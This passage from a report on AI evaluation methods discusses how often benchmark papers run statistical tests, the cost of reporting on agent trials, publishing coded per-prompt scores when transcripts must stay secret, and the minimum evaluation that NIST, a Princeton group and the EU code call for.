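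Research papers have similar gaps. Arawjo notes that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed ran any statistical test. Baltes and colleagues cite Evertz and colleagues, who reviewed 72 papers on security and software engineering and found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of those pitfalls.

### The cost of reporting on agents

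An agent may work on a single task for hours, so evaluators often run each task once and say that more trials are impractical. That is a fair reason to run fewer trials, but it doesn't justify reporting less about them, since most rows of the reporting table need no new trials. One trial on each of 100 tasks is enough for a valid interval for the general score, and the evaluator already has the score on each task. Only reruns and held-out tests take more computing, and an evaluator who can't run them can say so in the report.

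Writing everything down takes staff time. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have seldom caught on, so their tool collects the information from existing records. Standard evaluation software can log the settings and the outcome of every trial as it runs.

Secrecy is a better reason to hold back transcripts, which can reveal private prompts or dangerous material. Evaluators can still publish the scores, with one code number for each prompt and another for each prompt family. Readers can then compare models prompt by prompt without seeing the prompts.

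Repeated trials are the expensive part of supporting a claim. The Princeton University group wants them to be a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats their number as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. NIST's approach makes sense for a claim about average performance, because new tasks usually add more information than repeated trials do. The Princeton group is right about claims that an agent completes a task reliably, because one success doesn't show that the agent would succeed consistently.

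One compromise is to run a random 20 of the 100 tasks a second time, which adds about a fifth to the computing. If the agent's two results would differ on 30% of tasks like these, they will typically differ on between 20% and 40% of the 20 repeated tasks. That is precise enough to tell an erratic agent from a mostly consistent one.

Official guidance doesn't yet settle what the minimum should be. The network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice and what evaluators with few resources should do first. The EU code lets developers run lighter checks during development without meeting Appendix 3, but requires a full assessment before release. The same division would suit most evaluations that are expensive to run. For a routine check, one trial per task, an interval over tasks and the list of scores are enough. An evaluation that decides whether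 a company releases a model should use held-out tasks and be rerun independently.
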